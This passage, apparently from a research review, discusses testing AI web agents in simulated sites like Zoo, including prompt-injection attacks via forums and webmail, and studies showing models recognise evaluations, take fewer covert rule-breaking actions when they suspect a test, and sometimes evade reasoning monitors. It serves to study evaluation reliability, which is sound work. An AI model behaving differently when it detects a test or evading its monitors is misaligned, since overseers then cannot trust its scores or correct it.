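The evaluations that Grinstead and colleagues built on Zoo are proofs of concept. They show that one environment can test both an agent's ability and its security across linked sites, but they don't estimate how often agents would fall for attacks on the open web. Other researchers have begun to use Zoo. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) used its forum and webmail, because outsiders can easily post or send messages there, and added six new sites. Attackers controlled four of the new sites, and the other two delivered forged messages.

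All of Zoo's own addresses end in ".zoo", which no real shop or email provider uses. An agent that notices this could work out that nothing it does there has real consequences.

### Agents that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better with transcripts of agents using tools than with ordinary conversations, probably because a simulated office or shop contains more details that can look wrong.

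There is also evidence that this recognition changes what models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that they took covert actions less often when they believed this than when they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

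Written reasoning doesn't show everything a model has noticed. In safety tests described in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising artificial situations. The model then behaved worse in some of the tests.

Newer models may make this problem harder. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, also says the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model recognises tests more often, an unchanged score is weaker evidence that its behaviour in real use is unchanged.

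A simulator score can mislead even when the model doesn't intend to deceive. The model might transfer money from an obviously fake bank account without asking, because the transfer can't hurt anyone, and this would make it look more dangerous than it is.

Developers can respond by making tests look more like real use. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that takes past conversations with users, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next response. The test is realistic because the conversations come from real use. The method is harder to apply to agents, since a new agent may make a tool call that the old one never made, and the test then has to simulate the tool's reply.

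The obvious ways to improve replicas are to use ordinary web addresses, give accounts a plausible history, and remove placeholder names from the data. A developer can check whether these changes work by repeating the experiment of Needham and colleagues, asking a model to separate transcripts from the replica and transcripts from the real site. If the model can't do better than chance, the agent under test will probably struggle to recognise the replica too, although a more capable agent might still recognise it.

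### What an imperfect test can still support

Defenders of simulated tests reply that an imperfect test can still be useful, because a failure in a simulator can reveal a real weakness if the same thing could happen outside it. If an agent in Zoo forwards a password-reset link because it followed instructions in a forum post, the developer has a reason to fix it before release. Developers mainly need to check that the simulator didn't cause the failure with an unrealistic reply, as ToolEmu might.

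A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If an agent resists all 300 independent attacks in a test, its true failure rate on attacks of that kind could still be about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3/n for n attacks. At that rate, about 100 of every 10,000 such attacks would succeed. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same outside the simulator and that real attacks resemble those in the test, but a real attacker will look for the kinds of attack that the test left out.

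Comparisons between agents can survive a good deal of error. Suppose that a verifier accepts a share a of the failed attempts and rejects a share b of the successful ones. An agent with a true success rate p then gets the score

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

and the difference between two agents' scores is

m₁ − m₂ = (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂).

With WebJudge's error rates on set B (a = 0.40 and b = 0.12), a true lead of 10 points shrinks to a measured lead of 4.8 points. The better agent still scores higher, given enough tasks.

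This holds only if the verifier makes the same errors with both agents. Rosset and colleagues regraded two agents on three benchmarks with the Universal Verifier, and the results suggest that this isn't always so:

| Benchmark | Fara-7B, original / regraded, % | GPT-5, original / regraded, % | GPT-5's lead, original / regraded, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6 / 37.9 | 90.6 / 71.0 | 16.0 / 33.1 |
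| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2 / 15.8 | 62.0 / 48.6 | 29.8 / 32.8 |
| WebTailBench | 39.6 / 23.2 | 62.5 / 39.9 | 22.9 / 16.7 |

GPT-5 leads on every benchmark under both judges, but its lead doubles on WebVoyager and shrinks on WebTailBench. Of the Online-Mind2Web attempts that the Universal Verifier rejected, the original judge passed 23% of Fara-7B's and 49% of GPT-5's. This may be because a stronger agent's failures look more convincing, or because the Universal Verifier, which is strict, wrongly rejected some of GPT-5's successes.

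Changing the environment can change a ranking more than changing the judge does. Wei and colleagues compared their results with published scores on OSWorld-Verified, another benchmark of desktop software. Seven models had scores on both benchmarks, and the top four were the same on each. But GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model that specialises in operating computers, fell from 52.3% and fifth place on OSWorld-Verified to 5.7% and last place on Wei and colleagues' benchmark. A large lead in one environment is therefore reasonable evidence about general ability, but choosing between two similar agents using a single benchmark is risky.

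Simulator scores are most reliable for comparing two versions of one agent in the same environment, such as before and after a developer adds a defence against prompt injection. Many of the simulator's faults then affect both versions equally. The developer should still read some of the attempts, because the new version may have learned to exploit a defect or recognise the test. To predict the agent's success rate outside the simulator, the developer also needs results from the real system. A few hundred live attempts at harmless tasks would give an estimate of the agent's sim-to-real gap, but the estimate may not apply to purchases, refunds and other actions too risky to try.
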